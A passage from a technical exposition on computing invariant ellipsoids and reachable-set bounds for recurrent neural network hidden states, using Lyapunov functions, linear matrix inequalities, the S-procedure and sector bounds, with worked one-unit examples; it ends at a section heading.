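# Invariant ellipsoids and reachable-set bounds for the hidden states of recurrent neural networks

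## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and sets the hidden state cannot leave

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of earlier elements in a vector of n numbers, the hidden state h. At each step, it combines h with the current input u and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get the next hidden state, h⁺. The network uses the same weights at every step, so the update rule does not change.

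A recurrent network is a discrete-time dynamical system with an input, and most of the methods below come from control theory. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) treats recurrent networks this way, as systems whose behaviour depends on both their parameters and their inputs. Simulation shows where the hidden state goes only for the input sequences someone has tried. If every input stays within a known bound, a set that the state provably never leaves limits where the state can go for all allowed sequences of every length. Anything computed from the state, such as a prediction or a motor command, is then bounded too.

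### One form for many networks

A single set of equations covers the networks of interest:

h⁺ = A h + B w + E u,  v = C h + D u,  w = φ(v).

Here A, B, C, D and E are matrices, and φ is the activation, a scalar function such as tanh that acts on each entry of v separately. All the nonlinearity sits in w = φ(v), and the rest is linear algebra. Control theorists call such a loop a Lur'e system. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, analyse networks in this form, and so do Frank, Shakib and Staab (2026), in *Learning the dynamics of nonlinear systems with regional stability guarantees*, both with other letters. Four common networks fit as follows, each with E = 0:

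| Network | Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tanh | h⁺ = tanh(Wh + Uu) | 0 | I | W | U |
| Echo state | h⁺ = (1 − λ)h + λ tanh(Wh + Uu) | (1 − λ)I | λI | W | U |
| ReLU | h⁺ = max(0, Wh + Uu) | 0 | I | W | U |
| Residual | h⁺ = h + G φ(Wh + Uu) | I | G | W | U |

An echo state network keeps its recurrent weights W fixed at their random initial values, and training adjusts only a linear readout of the state. The leak λ is between 0 and 1. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (Singh and Raman, 2025) traces it to a continuous-time model. It equals the time step divided by the time constant of the units, so a small λ means a slow network. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

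Practical networks usually have a bias as well, a constant vector b inside the activation, so that w = φ(Ch + Du + b). The common form has no place for b. The usual remedy is to shift coordinates. Pick a constant input ū, most often zero, and find a hidden state h* that the network maps to itself under that input. Such a state is an equilibrium. Write v* for the argument of φ there, and measure the state, the argument and the input from these values: x = h − h*, s = v − v*, ũ = u − ū. Subtracting the equilibrium equation from the update leaves

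x⁺ = A x + B φ̃(s) + E ũ,  s = C x + D ũ,  φ̃(s) = φ(s + v*) − φ(v*).

The shift removes the bias and gives φ̃(0) = 0, so the origin is an equilibrium. However, φ̃ is generally not symmetric about zero, even when the original activation is. For the single unit h⁺ = tanh(0.5h + 0.5), the equilibrium is h* ≈ 0.688 with v* ≈ 0.844, and the shifted activation ranges from −1.688 to 0.312 instead of from −1 to 1. In a larger network, each unit gets its own shifted function. A plain tanh network always has an equilibrium to shift to, because a continuous map of a box into itself has a fixed point (Brouwer's theorem). By contrast, the ReLU unit h⁺ = max(0, h + 1) has no equilibrium.

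D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, instead append the constant 1 to the input vector, so b becomes part of the input matrix. This doesn't weaken their result, because they compare two trajectories of one network and the constant cancels in the difference. For an invariant set, however, it can make the bound much looser. An analysis that constrains only the length of the extended input must allow for a bias that flips sign from one step to the next, even though the real bias is constant.

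### Reachable sets and invariant sets

The bounded input set contains every input the analysis allows at a single step. Frank and colleagues take all u with |u| ≤ δ, where |u| is the Euclidean length of u. The analysis covers every input sequence that stays within this bound at each step, including the worst case.

The reachable set consists of all hidden states the network can reach, in any number of steps, from the given initial states under allowed inputs. A set S is invariant if h⁺ is in S for every h in S and every allowed input u. Horváth, Song and Terlaky (2016), in *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, use the same definition for systems without inputs. The control literature adds qualifiers to "invariant", as in the title *On Maximal Robustly Positively Invariant Sets*. "Positively" and "forward" refer to the direction of time, and "robustly" refers to uncontrolled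 inputs or disturbances.

A one-unit network illustrates how invariant and reachable sets are related. Let h⁺ = tanh(0.5h + u) with |u| ≤ 0.25, starting from h = 0. If h lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the argument of tanh has size at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Since tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462, h⁺ also lies in this interval, so the interval is invariant. The initial state 0 is inside it, so by induction the state stays inside for input sequences of any length. The same argument shows that any invariant set containing the initial states contains the whole reachable set.

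The true reachable set of this unit is a little smaller. After one step the state can be anywhere within ±0.245, after two within ±0.356, after three within ±0.404 and after four within ±0.423. The bound approaches 0.437, the solution of r = tanh(0.5r + 0.25), without reaching it. The invariant interval is therefore about 14 per cent wider than the reachable set, but it requires only a single check instead of an endless computation.

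A set can contain the starting state and still fail to bound the run. The interval ±0.3 contains 0 and every state the unit can reach from 0 in one step, but h = 0.3 and u = 0.25 give tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.380, which is outside the interval. The interval ±0.5 does not bound a run that starts at h = 0.8, because it does not contain the starting state. The larger interval ±0.8 does, since the next state's magnitude is at most tanh(0.65) ≈ 0.572.

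Staying in a set is also a weaker property than losing all dependence on the initial state, though much of the literature on recurrent networks concerns the stronger property. An echo state network has the echo state property if any two trajectories under the same input converge to each other, whatever their initial states. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) gives as a necessary condition that the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix be below 1 in magnitude. Singh and Raman give a sufficient condition, (1 − λ) + λ‖W‖L < 1, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector and L bounds the slope of the activation. The unit h⁺ = tanh(2h) violates both conditions. It converges to about 0.958 from 0.1 and to about −0.958 from −0.1, so its state always keeps its initial sign. The interval from −1 to 1 is still invariant for this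 unit. Some tasks require this dependence on the initial state. The *Echo Index* paper describes a network that must keep a running sum modulo N, so it has to respond to the same input sequence in N different ways, depending on its initial state.

### What comes free, and what does not

The hidden state of a plain tanh network is an output of tanh, so from the first step on it lies in the box [−1, 1]ⁿ for any weights and inputs. In an echo state network, the next state is a weighted average of the current state and a point in the box, so the box is also invariant, though a state that starts outside may approach it without ever entering.

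Other architectures have invariant boxes of other sizes. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies a gated network, which multiplies its signals by factors between 0 and 1, called gates. Each entry of its next state is a sum of two terms of size at most 1, so [−2, 2]ⁿ is invariant for any input. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two vectors. One passes through tanh, so its entries lie between −1 and 1. For the other, the cell state, *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems* (2019) shows that each entry stays within ±ī c̄ / (1 − f̄), where ī bounds the input gate, c̄ bounds the size of the new candidate value, and f̄ bounds the forget gate, the share of the old cell state that survives a step. With ī = 0.8 and c̄ = 1, the bound is 8 for f̄ = 0.9 and 80 for f̄ = 0.99, so it becomes less informative as the LSTM can retain more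 of its cell state.

Tanh-type networks always have an invariant set, so the open question is how tight it can be made. One way to tighten an invariant set S is to replace it with the set of all successors of its points. The new set lies inside S because S is invariant, and it is itself invariant because its points are also in S, so their successors belong to the new set. For the unit above, repeating this step shrinks the interval ±1 to ±0.635, then ±0.514, ±0.467 and ±0.449, converging to ±0.437. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) proves a similar result for LSTMs whose inputs lie in a box, giving a sequence of invariant sets, each inside the one before. With many units, the image of a box is no longer a box, and enclosing it in one adds slack, because the enclosing box includes states where two units peak together even if they never do.

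The ReLU function has no upper bound, so a ReLU network may have no bounded invariant set. Take h⁺ = max(0, wh + u) with |u| ≤ δ. For 0 ≤ w < 1, the interval [0, δ/(1 − w)] is invariant. With δ = 0.25, its upper end is 0.5 for w = 0.5 and 2.5 for w = 0.9. At w = 1, a constant input δ adds δ at every step, so every invariant set is unbounded. A bounded invariant set can still exist when |w| > 1. With w = −2, the interval [0, δ] is invariant because a positive state can only lower the next one.

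The state of a residual network can grow without bound even when its activation is bounded. Under the constant input δ, the unit h⁺ = h + tanh(u) gains tanh(δ) at each step, although no single increment exceeds 1. If the state also enters the activation with a negative weight, as in h⁺ = h + tanh(u − h), the interval from −δ to δ becomes invariant. The problem in the unit without feedback is the matrix A, which is the identity for a residual network. *A Basic Recurrent Neural Network Model* (2016) calls a linear term with a stable matrix, whose eigenvalues are all below 1 in size, crucial for keeping all trajectories bounded. *Generalized Outer Bounds on the Finite Geometric Sum of Ellipsoids* (2020) proves a related result for linear systems with inputs confined to ellipsoids: if the state matrix is stable, the ellipsoidal bound on the reachable set stays bounded as the horizon grows. When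 φ is bounded, as tanh is, w acts like another bounded input, and a stable A is enough for a bounded invariant set to exist. A stable A is not enough when φ is ReLU, as the unit with A = 0 and w = 1 shows.

Some networks fall between these cases, with a bounded invariant set around the origin and trajectories outside it that diverge. Frank and colleagues use such a network as a test system. It has two states, and its activation is the deadzone, which is zero when its argument lies between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 1 outside that interval. Near the origin only A acts, and its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.96. Far from the origin, where both units are active with the same sign, the effective matrix A + BC has an eigenvalue of about 1.10, which causes some of the trajectories in their data set to diverge. Stability can therefore be proved only for a region of the state space.

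### Ellipsoids, polytopes and boxes

To compute with a set one needs a finite description of it. An ellipsoid with centre c is the set of all h with

(h − c)ᵀP(h − c) ≤ 1,

where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that zᵀPz > 0 for every nonzero vector z. The axes point along the eigenvectors of P, and the half-length of each axis is 1/√μ for the corresponding eigenvalue μ. A large eigenvalue means a thin ellipsoid in that direction. The volume is that of the unit ball divided by √det P. For example, let P have rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Its eigenvalues are 8 and 2, so the half-axes are about 0.354 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and 0.707 along (1, −1), and the area is π/4 ≈ 0.785. The ellipse records that the two units tend to have opposite signs when they are large. The smallest box around it has half-width √(5/16) ≈ 0.559 in each coordinate and an area of 1.25.

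A polytope is a bounded set that finitely many linear inequalities cut out, Gh ≤ g, with one row of G for each face. A box is the special case with two faces per coordinate. The descriptions differ in length:

| Set | Numbers needed | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2n | 200 |
| Ellipsoid | n(n + 1)/2 for P, n for c | 5,150 |
| Polytope with m faces | m(n + 1) | 101 per face |

The polytope is the most flexible of the three, since it can approximate any convex shape if m is large enough. However, m has no natural limit, while the size of an ellipsoid's description depends only on n. The drawback of ellipsoids is their fixed shape. The smallest ellipsoid around the box [−1, 1]ⁿ is a ball of radius √n, which for 100 units lets a single coordinate reach 10. The two kinds of set can be combined, because a state in the intersection of two invariant sets has its successor in both, so the intersection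 is also invariant. A tanh network can keep its box, which is automatically invariant, and add an ellipsoid that cuts off the corners.

### Lyapunov functions, matrix inequalities and the S-procedure

The search for an invariant ellipsoid uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each hidden state a number that is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases along trajectories. Once V falls below a level it stays below it, so every set of the form V(h) ≤ c, with c constant, is invariant. When V(h) = hᵀPh, these sets are ellipsoids. Blanchini and Miani (2008) build much of *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* on this link between Lyapunov functions and invariant sets, and also derive Lyapunov functions from sets.

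In the linear system h⁺ = Ah, where A has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), both eigenvalues of A are 0.5, so every trajectory converges to zero. The squared length still does not work as V, because it rises from 1 to 1.25 when the state (0, 1) goes to (1, 0.5). Weighting the second coordinate by 4 gives V = h₁² + 4h₂², which falls from 4 to 2 on the same step.

Substituting the update h⁺ = Ah into V gives V(h⁺) − V(h) = hᵀ(AᵀPA − P)h, which is negative for every nonzero h exactly when AᵀPA − P is negative definite. This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) because it requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on the unknown P to be negative definite. Invariance requires only the non-strict version. Horváth and colleagues show that the ellipsoid hᵀPh ≤ 1 is invariant for h⁺ = Ah if and only if AᵀPA − P is negative semidefinite, which allows V to stay constant.

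In the example, let P be diagonal with entries 1 and p. Then P − AᵀPA has rows (0.75, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.75p − 1), and it is positive semidefinite exactly when p ≥ 16/9. Minimising p subject to this LMI is a small semidefinite program (SDP), a problem that minimises a linear objective under linear matrix inequalities. The minimum, p = 16/9, gives the tallest invariant ellipse of this type, with half-axes 1 and 0.75. Standard solvers handle larger problems in time that grows polynomially with problem size.

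Often the unknowns multiply each other, so the condition is not linear. The Schur complement can make many such conditions linear. A symmetric block matrix with rows (Q, M) and (Mᵀ, R) is positive definite exactly when R and Q − MR⁻¹Mᵀ both are. So the quadratic condition y > x² holds exactly when the matrix with rows (y, x) and (x, 1) is positive definite, and that matrix is linear in x and y. With x = 3, y = 10 gives determinant 1 and passes, while y = 8 gives determinant −1 and fails. La Bella and colleagues set S = P⁻¹ and use the Schur complement to turn the stability condition AᵀPA − P ≺ 0 (≺ 0 means negative definite) into positive definiteness of the block matrix with rows (S, SAᵀ) and (AS, S). If A depends on a controller still to be designed, treating the product AS as a new unknown can keep the problem linear.

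Inputs call for one more tool. Invariance under bounded inputs is an implication between quadratic inequalities: if hᵀPh ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ δ, then the next state also satisfies the ellipsoid's inequality. The S-procedure proves such an implication by adding up the assumptions with non-negative multipliers. Drop the tanh from the running example for a moment, which leaves h⁺ = 0.5h + u with |u| ≤ 0.25, and ask again about the interval ±0.5. The claim is that 0.25 − (0.5h + u)² is non-negative whenever 0.25 − h² and 0.0625 − u² are. Multiply the assumption on h by 0.5 and the assumption on u by 2, and subtract both from the claim:

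0.25 − (0.5h + u)² − 0.5(0.25 − h²) − 2(0.0625 − u²) = (0.5h − u)².

The right-hand side is a square, so it is never negative, which proves the claim. Because |tanh(v)| ≤ |v|, the interval is also invariant for the tanh unit.

The multipliers act as weights in an average. Let V = 4h², so that the interval is the set V ≤ 1. The same identity then gives V(h⁺) ≤ 0.5 V(h) + 0.5 (u/0.25)², so the next value of V is at most the average of two numbers, neither of which exceeds 1. *Combining Robust Control and Machine Learning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2023), which applies echo state networks to control, relies on a similar lemma. For disturbances of length at most 1, the lemma uses a Lyapunov function and a scalar between 0 and 1 to obtain a set that no trajectory starting inside it leaves.

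In a full network, each activation supplies another quadratic inequality, which enters the sum with its own multiplier. For example, tanh(v) always lies between 0 and v, so w = tanh(v) satisfies w(v − w) ≥ 0. Finding P and the multipliers together is then a semidefinite program. With a single assumption, the S-procedure is exact if some point satisfies the assumption strictly. The S-lemma, which Horváth and colleagues state in full, then guarantees a suitable multiplier whenever the implication is true. With two or more assumptions, this guarantee does not hold in general. An ellipsoid can be invariant even when no suitable multipliers exist, so a solver that finds none has not shown that the state can leave the ellipsoid.

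## Computing an invariant ellipsoid with one semidefinite program

The S-procedure example with h⁺ = 0.5h + u needed only two multipliers, which can be found with simple arithmetic. A network with n units needs a matrix P and one multiplier for each activation. A solver can find them all at once if the activation obeys a sector bound, meaning that its graph lies between two lines through the same point.

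### The sector from 0 to 1

The basic method assumes only that the graph of φ lies between the horizontal axis and the line w = v. *Reach-SDP* (2020), a method for bounding the states of control loops that contain a neural network, allows the two lines to have any slopes a ≤ b with a ≥ 0. The condition is then (w − av)(bv − w) ≥ 0, where w = φ(v). With a = 0 and b = 1 this becomes w(v − w) ≥ 0, which tanh satisfies.

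La Bella and colleagues prove the inequality for a family of sigmoid functions, assuming that φ passes through the origin, never decreases and never rises faster than slope 1. These properties give 0 ≤ φ(v) ≤ v for v > 0 and v ≤ φ(v) ≤ 0 for v < 0. ReLU, saturation (which clips v to [−1, 1]) and the deadzone have the same properties. The argument also works around any other point of the graph, so the shifted activation φ̃ of a network with a bias lies in the same sector.

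Multiplying the inequality of the i-th unit by a number Λᵢ ≥ 0 and adding over all units gives

wᵀΛ(v − w) ≥ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. Λ has to be diagonal because products across units can have either sign. If v = (2, −2) and w = (1, −1), both units respect the sector, yet w₁(v₂ − w₂) = −1.

### From the sector to a matrix inequality

Let V(h) = hᵀPh and choose a number α with 0 ≤ α < 1. The method looks for P and Λ such that

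V(h⁺) − α²V(h) − |u|² + 2wᵀΛ(v − w) ≤ 0

for all vectors h, w and u, where h⁺ = Ah + Bw + Eu and v = Ch + Du. The inequality treats w as a free vector, as if the network could choose it independently of v. For any w that the activations can really produce, the last term is non-negative, so the other three terms must sum to zero or less:

V(h⁺) ≤ α²V(h) + |u|².

For a w outside the sector the last term can be negative, which makes the requirement easier to meet where nothing is at stake.

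Substituting the network equations turns the left-hand side into a quadratic form in h, w and u. Its matrix has these blocks:

| | h | w | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | AᵀPA − α²P | AᵀPB + CᵀΛ | AᵀPE |
| w | BᵀPA + ΛC | BᵀPB − 2Λ | BᵀPE + ΛD |
| u | EᵀPA | EᵀPB + DᵀΛ | EᵀPE − I |

The requirement holds for all h, w and u exactly when this matrix is negative semidefinite. For a fixed α, every block is linear in P and Λ, so the condition is an LMI. For a plain tanh network with 100 units and 10 inputs, the matrix has 210 rows, and the unknowns are the 5,050 free entries of P and the 100 diagonal entries of Λ.

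### The level that the state cannot cross

Suppose |u| ≤ δ and V(h) ≤ δ²/(1 − α²). Then

V(h⁺) ≤ α²δ²/(1 − α²) + δ² = δ²/(1 − α²),

so the ellipsoid V(h) ≤ δ²/(1 − α²) is invariant. In the form hᵀP̂h ≤ 1, its matrix is P̂ = (1 − α²)P/δ². In these units the inequality reads V̂(h⁺) ≤ α²V̂(h) + (1 − α²)|u|²/δ², a weighted average like the one in the S-procedure example. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) contains a lemma of the same kind, which gives conditions for an ellipsoid of the form vᵀPv ≤ γ to be forward invariant.

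A trajectory that starts outside the ellipsoid moves towards it, because any excess of V over the level shrinks to at most α² times its previous value at each step. The half-axes of the ellipsoid are proportional to the input bound δ, and the best P and α do not depend on δ, because the sector inequality still holds when its variables are all scaled by the same factor. The tanh function does not scale this way, and the one-unit example shows how much looser the bound becomes when this is ignored.

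Applying the inequality repeatedly from h = 0 gives

V(h_k) ≤ |u_{k−1}|² + α²|u_{k−2}|² + α⁴|u_{k−3}|² + …

The method first bounds the state by the energy of past inputs, discounted by α² per step, and then replaces every |u|² by δ². The second step can loosen the bound even for a linear network, because an input sequence can contain a burst much larger than δ and still have the same discounted energy as a sequence with |u| = δ at every step. The ellipsoid must contain the states that such a burst would produce, even though the input bound excludes it.

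### Origins in control theory

The method comes from the chapter on input and output properties in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* by Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994). For the continuous-time linear system dh/dt = Ah + Eu, they require that V not increase whenever V ≥ 1 and |u| ≤ 1. The S-procedure gives one multiplier for each of these two conditions. They show that the two multipliers can be set equal without loss of generality, which leaves a single number α and the requirement that the matrix with rows (AᵀP + PA + αP, PE) and (EᵀP, −αI) be negative semidefinite. The ellipsoid V ≤ 1 then contains every state the system can reach from zero with inputs satisfying |u| ≤ 1.

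The continuous-time α is a decay rate, and 1 − α² plays the same role for a single step in discrete time. In continuous time it is enough to control V outside the ellipsoid, because a trajectory must cross the boundary V = 1 to leave. A discrete trajectory can jump over the boundary, so the discrete inequality must also hold inside the ellipsoid, and the version with α² does. For example, a map that sends every state with |h| ≥ 1 to 0 and every state with |h| < 1 to 2 lowers |h| everywhere outside the interval [−1, 1], but it sends every interior state out of that interval.

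Ellipsoidal bounds on such reachable sets are older than the LMI formulation. Boyd and colleagues cite Schweppe, who in 1973 used ellipsoids that change over time according to a matrix differential equation. Boyd and colleagues also explain α as an exponential weighting of the input over time, the continuous-time counterpart of the discount above. For inputs with limited total energy instead of a limited peak, they find that the smallest ellipsoid for a controllable linear system is exactly the reachable set.

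The same chapter handles nonlinearities that satisfy |pᵢ| ≤ |qᵢ| for each unit, where q is the input and p the output. A nonlinearity in the sector from 0 to 1, with input v and output w, takes this form with q = v after the substitution w = (v + p)/2, because w(v − w) = (v² − p²)/4. Boyd and colleagues write out the LMI for inputs with limited energy, with a separate multiplier for each unit. They leave the case a recurrent network needs, inputs with a limited peak, to the reader. They credit Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii, in the early 1980s, with first turning the search for a Lyapunov function for a loop with several nonlinearities into a convex optimisation problem.

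### Searching over α and choosing what to minimise

If α is also unknown, the term α²P multiplies two unknowns and the condition is no longer an LMI. The standard remedy is a line search that solves the SDP for a series of fixed α values. This takes little compute because α is a single number between 0 and 1. Setting u = 0 and w = v = Ch in the main inequality makes the sector term vanish and leaves V((A + BC)h) ≤ α²V(h). Setting w = 0 instead leaves V(Ah) ≤ α²V(h). So α must be at least as large as the largest eigenvalue magnitude of A and of A + BC, and the search can skip smaller values.

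The bound is loose near both ends of the remaining interval. Near the lower end, the inequality requires decay almost as fast as the network can achieve, which leaves little room for the input and forces P to be small. As α approaches 1, P can be larger, but the level δ²/(1 − α²) grows without limit. The best α lies in between.

For each α, the solver also needs an objective, and different objectives give different ellipsoids. Let ℓ = δ²/(1 − α²). Three common choices are:

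| Objective | Quantity to minimise | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | −log det P | the size of the set as a whole |
| Trace | tr P⁻¹ | the sum of the squared half-axes, which is ℓ tr P⁻¹ |
| Width along q | qᵀP⁻¹q | the largest value of \|qᵀh\| on the ellipsoid, which is √(ℓ qᵀP⁻¹q) |

The volume objective is convex but not linear, so the problem is not strictly an SDP, though many solvers accept it. The other two objectives become linear through the Schur complement. For the width, the solver minimises a number γ subject to the block matrix with rows (P, q) and (qᵀ, γ) being positive semidefinite, which implies γ ≥ qᵀP⁻¹q.

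An ellipsoid with a small volume can still be long in one direction. An ellipse with half-axes 0.05 and 10 has an area of about 1.57, half that of the unit disc, but it lets the state reach 10 along its long axis. When the hidden state matters only through an output y = qᵀh, such as a motor command, the width along q is the quantity to minimise. Boyd and colleagues use this to test whether a reachable set stays inside a polytope, and they note that each face can have its own ellipsoid. Ten outputs then take ten separate searches, and all ten bounds hold at once.

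### One unit worked through

Take h⁺ = 0.8 tanh(h) + u with |u| ≤ 0.5. In the common form, A = 0, B = 0.8, C = 1, D = 0 and E = 1, and both P and Λ are single numbers. Since A + BC = 0.8, the search runs over α² between 0.64 and 1. For each α the LMI has a solution exactly when P ≤ 1 − 0.64/α², and the largest such P gives the narrowest interval:

| α² | Largest P | Bound on \|h\| |
|---|---|---|
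| 0.65 | 0.015 | 6.81 |
| 0.70 | 0.086 | 3.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 2.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.289 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.354 | 8.41 |

The best value is α² = 0.8, with P = 0.2 and Λ = 0.16. The left-hand side of the main inequality is then

0.2(0.8w + u)² − 0.16h² − u² + 0.32w(h − w) = −0.16(h − w)² − 0.032(w − 5u)²,

which is never positive. The level is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, so 0.2h² ≤ 1.25 and |h| ≤ 2.5.

Both squares vanish at u = 0.5 and h = w = 2.5. If the activation were the identity, the unit would be h⁺ = 0.8h + u, and a constant input of 0.5 would drive h to 2.5. The identity lies in the sector from 0 to 1, so the certificate must cover this case, and no method that uses only the sector condition can prove a smaller bound for this unit. The real activation outputs tanh(2.5) ≈ 0.987 at that point.

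The conditions so far leave out the bound |tanh| ≤ 1, which gives wᵢ² ≤ 1 for each unit. The S-procedure can include it by adding a term Mᵢ(1 − wᵢ²) for each unit, with Mᵢ ≥ 0. If M is the diagonal matrix of the Mᵢ, the w–w block becomes BᵀPB − 2Λ − M and the level becomes (δ² + ΣMᵢ)/(1 − α²). For the one-unit network, the best choice is α = 0, Λ = 0, M = 0.4 and P = 1/2.6, which gives V ≤ 0.65 and |h| ≤ 1.3. The same bound on |h| follows directly from |0.8w + u| ≤ 0.8 + 0.5.

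The solution has α = 0 and Λ = 0, so it ignores the old state and bounds the next state by treating w as a second input of size at most 1. *A Basic Recurrent Neural Network Model* uses the same idea in its appendix, where it combines the activation output, the input and the bias into one bounded vector. It shows that a quadratic function decreases whenever the state is outside a certain ellipsoid. To simplify the calculation, it then uses the squared length of the state as the quadratic function, which requires every singular value of A to be below 1. This is stricter than the paper's stated condition on the eigenvalues. The two-state linear example in the previous section meets the eigenvalue condition but not the singular value condition.

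The exact bound r for the unit solves r = 0.8 tanh(r) + 0.5, which gives r ≈ 1.156. If |h| ≤ r, then |h⁺| ≤ r, and a constant input of 0.5 brings the state arbitrarily close to r. The drop from 2.5 to 1.3 comes from the saturation of tanh, which the sector constraint does not capture. The remaining gap, from 1.3 to 1.156, comes from the rounded shape of tanh. At h = 1.3 the two constraints allow w = 1, while tanh(1.3) is about 0.862. Using an ellipsoid adds no error here, because in one dimension a centred ellipsoid is an interval.

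The importance of each loss depends on the size of the input. For this unit the sector alone gives 5δ, and both constraints together give the smaller of 5δ and 0.8 + δ:

| δ | Sector only | Sector and w² ≤ 1 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.233 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.666 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.156 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

For small inputs, the unit works near the origin, where tanh is almost the identity, and the sector bound is nearly exact. For large inputs, the unit saturates and w² ≤ 1 is nearly exact. The relative error is largest in between, at δ = 0.2, where the two constraints give the same bound, which is 50 per cent too large.

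For a unit with a bias, the constraint must use the limits of the shifted activation. With the limits −1.688 and 0.312 from the previous section, the constraint is (w + 1.688)(0.312 − w) ≥ 0. It has a term linear in w, so the matrix inequality needs an extra row and column for the constant 1.

### Losses that appear only with many units

In a larger network the S-procedure can be conservative. An activation in the sector multiplies its argument by a factor between 0 and 1 that can change at each step, so when u = 0 the next state is (A + BTC)h, where T is a diagonal matrix of these factors. V falls for every possible T if it falls for the extreme ones, whose entries are all 0 or 1. Checking these directly adds no conservatism, but there are 2ⁿ of them, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. Boyd and colleagues compare this check with the S-procedure's LMI, which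 has a diagonal matrix of multipliers. The LMI grows polynomially with the number of nonlinearities, but it is only a sufficient condition.

Using an ellipsoid loosens the bound further, even for linear systems. Boyd and colleagues report a family of linear systems with n state variables, a given starting state and no further input. For these systems, the best bound an invariant ellipsoid can give on the output's peak is 2n − 1 times the true peak. When n = 2, the output is close to 2e^{−bt} − e^{−at}, where b is much larger than a. It starts at 1 and swings to about −1 before dying out, so its magnitude never exceeds 1, but the best ellipsoid bound is 3. The bound is loose because the ellipsoid also contains states that the trajectory never visits, in which the two terms have the same sign. Boyd and colleagues conjecture that 2n − 1 is the worst possible factor, which would be 199 for a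 system with 100 state variables.

### What a solution implies about the network

La Bella and colleagues use the global-sector LMI to test networks without external inputs for global exponential stability. Their Lemma 2 shows, in the notation used here, that the LMI is solvable only if the linear systems h⁺ = Ah and h⁺ = (A + BC)h are both stable and share a quadratic Lyapunov function V. The first system sets every activation to zero and the second replaces every activation with the identity, which are the two edges of the sector. La Bella and colleagues derive this condition from sub-blocks of the LMI with the Schur complement. It also follows from the substitutions w = 0 and w = Ch that set the lower end of the line search.

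The same argument applies to more than the two edges. With u = 0 and w = TCh for any diagonal T with entries 0 or 1, the sector term is again zero, and the main inequality gives V((A + BTC)h) ≤ α²V(h). The same V must therefore satisfy this inequality for all 2ⁿ choices of T. For example, a plain tanh network whose weight matrix W has rows (1.5, −2) and (1, −1) passes the test at each edge separately, because A = 0 and the eigenvalues of W have magnitude 0.707. However, T = diag(1, 0), which sets the second unit to zero and replaces the first unit's tanh with the identity, gives a system with the eigenvalue 1.5, so the LMI has no solution for any α below 1.

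A solution also implies that, under zero input, V shrinks by at least the factor α² at every step, so all trajectories converge to the origin, which is the only equilibrium. The basic method therefore cannot certify any network that needs several equilibria to perform its task. For example, it fails for the unit h⁺ = tanh(2h), where A + BC = 2, even though the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant.

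Adding w² ≤ 1 removes part of this restriction. The substitution w = Ch no longer gives a contradiction, because large values of w violate the new constraint, and for tanh(2h) the extended LMI recovers the interval [−1, 1]. However, the certificate now proves only that the state stays bounded, not that it converges. The condition on A remains, since w = 0 satisfies every constraint.

That last condition excludes several classes of systems. A residual network has A = I, so neither version of the LMI can succeed, even for a unit like h⁺ = h + tanh(u − h) that has a bounded invariant interval. La Bella and colleagues give control loops with integral action as another example. Such a loop accumulates past error in a state that never decays on its own, so A has an eigenvalue equal to 1. They find the global condition often too conservative for practical use, so they turn to regional certificates.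 Frank and colleagues also use a regional guarantee when they train networks on data, requiring a compact set to be invariant for all inputs in a given set. A regional certificate can exclude the case w = 0 far from the equilibrium, because a tanh unit with a large argument always has a large output.

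## Sector bounds that hold only near an operating point

The global method fails whenever A is not stable, because it must allow for every unit outputting zero. But if the argument of a tanh unit stays within r of zero, its output is at least a fixed fraction of the argument in magnitude, and a proof can use that fraction.

### The chord below tanh

For v ≥ 0 the tanh function is concave, so between 0 and r its graph lies on or above the chord from the origin to the point (r, tanh(r)). On the negative side the picture is the same, turned by half a circle. So for |v| ≤ r and w = tanh(v),

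(w − av)(v − w) ≥ 0, with a = tanh(r)/r.

This is a local sector bound. Its upper slope is still 1, and its lower slope a depends on how far the argument may go:

| r | Lower slope tanh(r)/r |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 0.762 |
| 1.5 | 0.603 |
| 2 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 0.200 |

For large r the slope is close to 1/r, and the global sector is the limit a = 0.

Consider h⁺ = 1.5h − tanh(h), an unstable linear system with tanh feedback. The global LMI has no solution because A = 1.5. On |h| ≤ r, tanh(h) equals th for some t between a = tanh(r)/r and 1, so h⁺ = (1.5 − t)h. The factor 1.5 − t is always below 1 if a > 0.5, which holds for r < 1.915. The interval [−1.9, 1.9] is therefore invariant, and every trajectory in it converges to zero. The bound is exact for this system because ±1.915 are equilibria and states beyond them diverge. For example, one step takes 1.9 to 1.894 and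 2 to 2.036.

Restricting the interval does not tighten the sector bound for a ReLU unit at v = 0, because the output is zero for every negative argument, however close to zero. Restriction helps only when the equilibrium argument is away from the kink. If that argument is 2, for example, the unit is exactly the identity for all arguments within 2 of it.

### Bounds about a non-zero point

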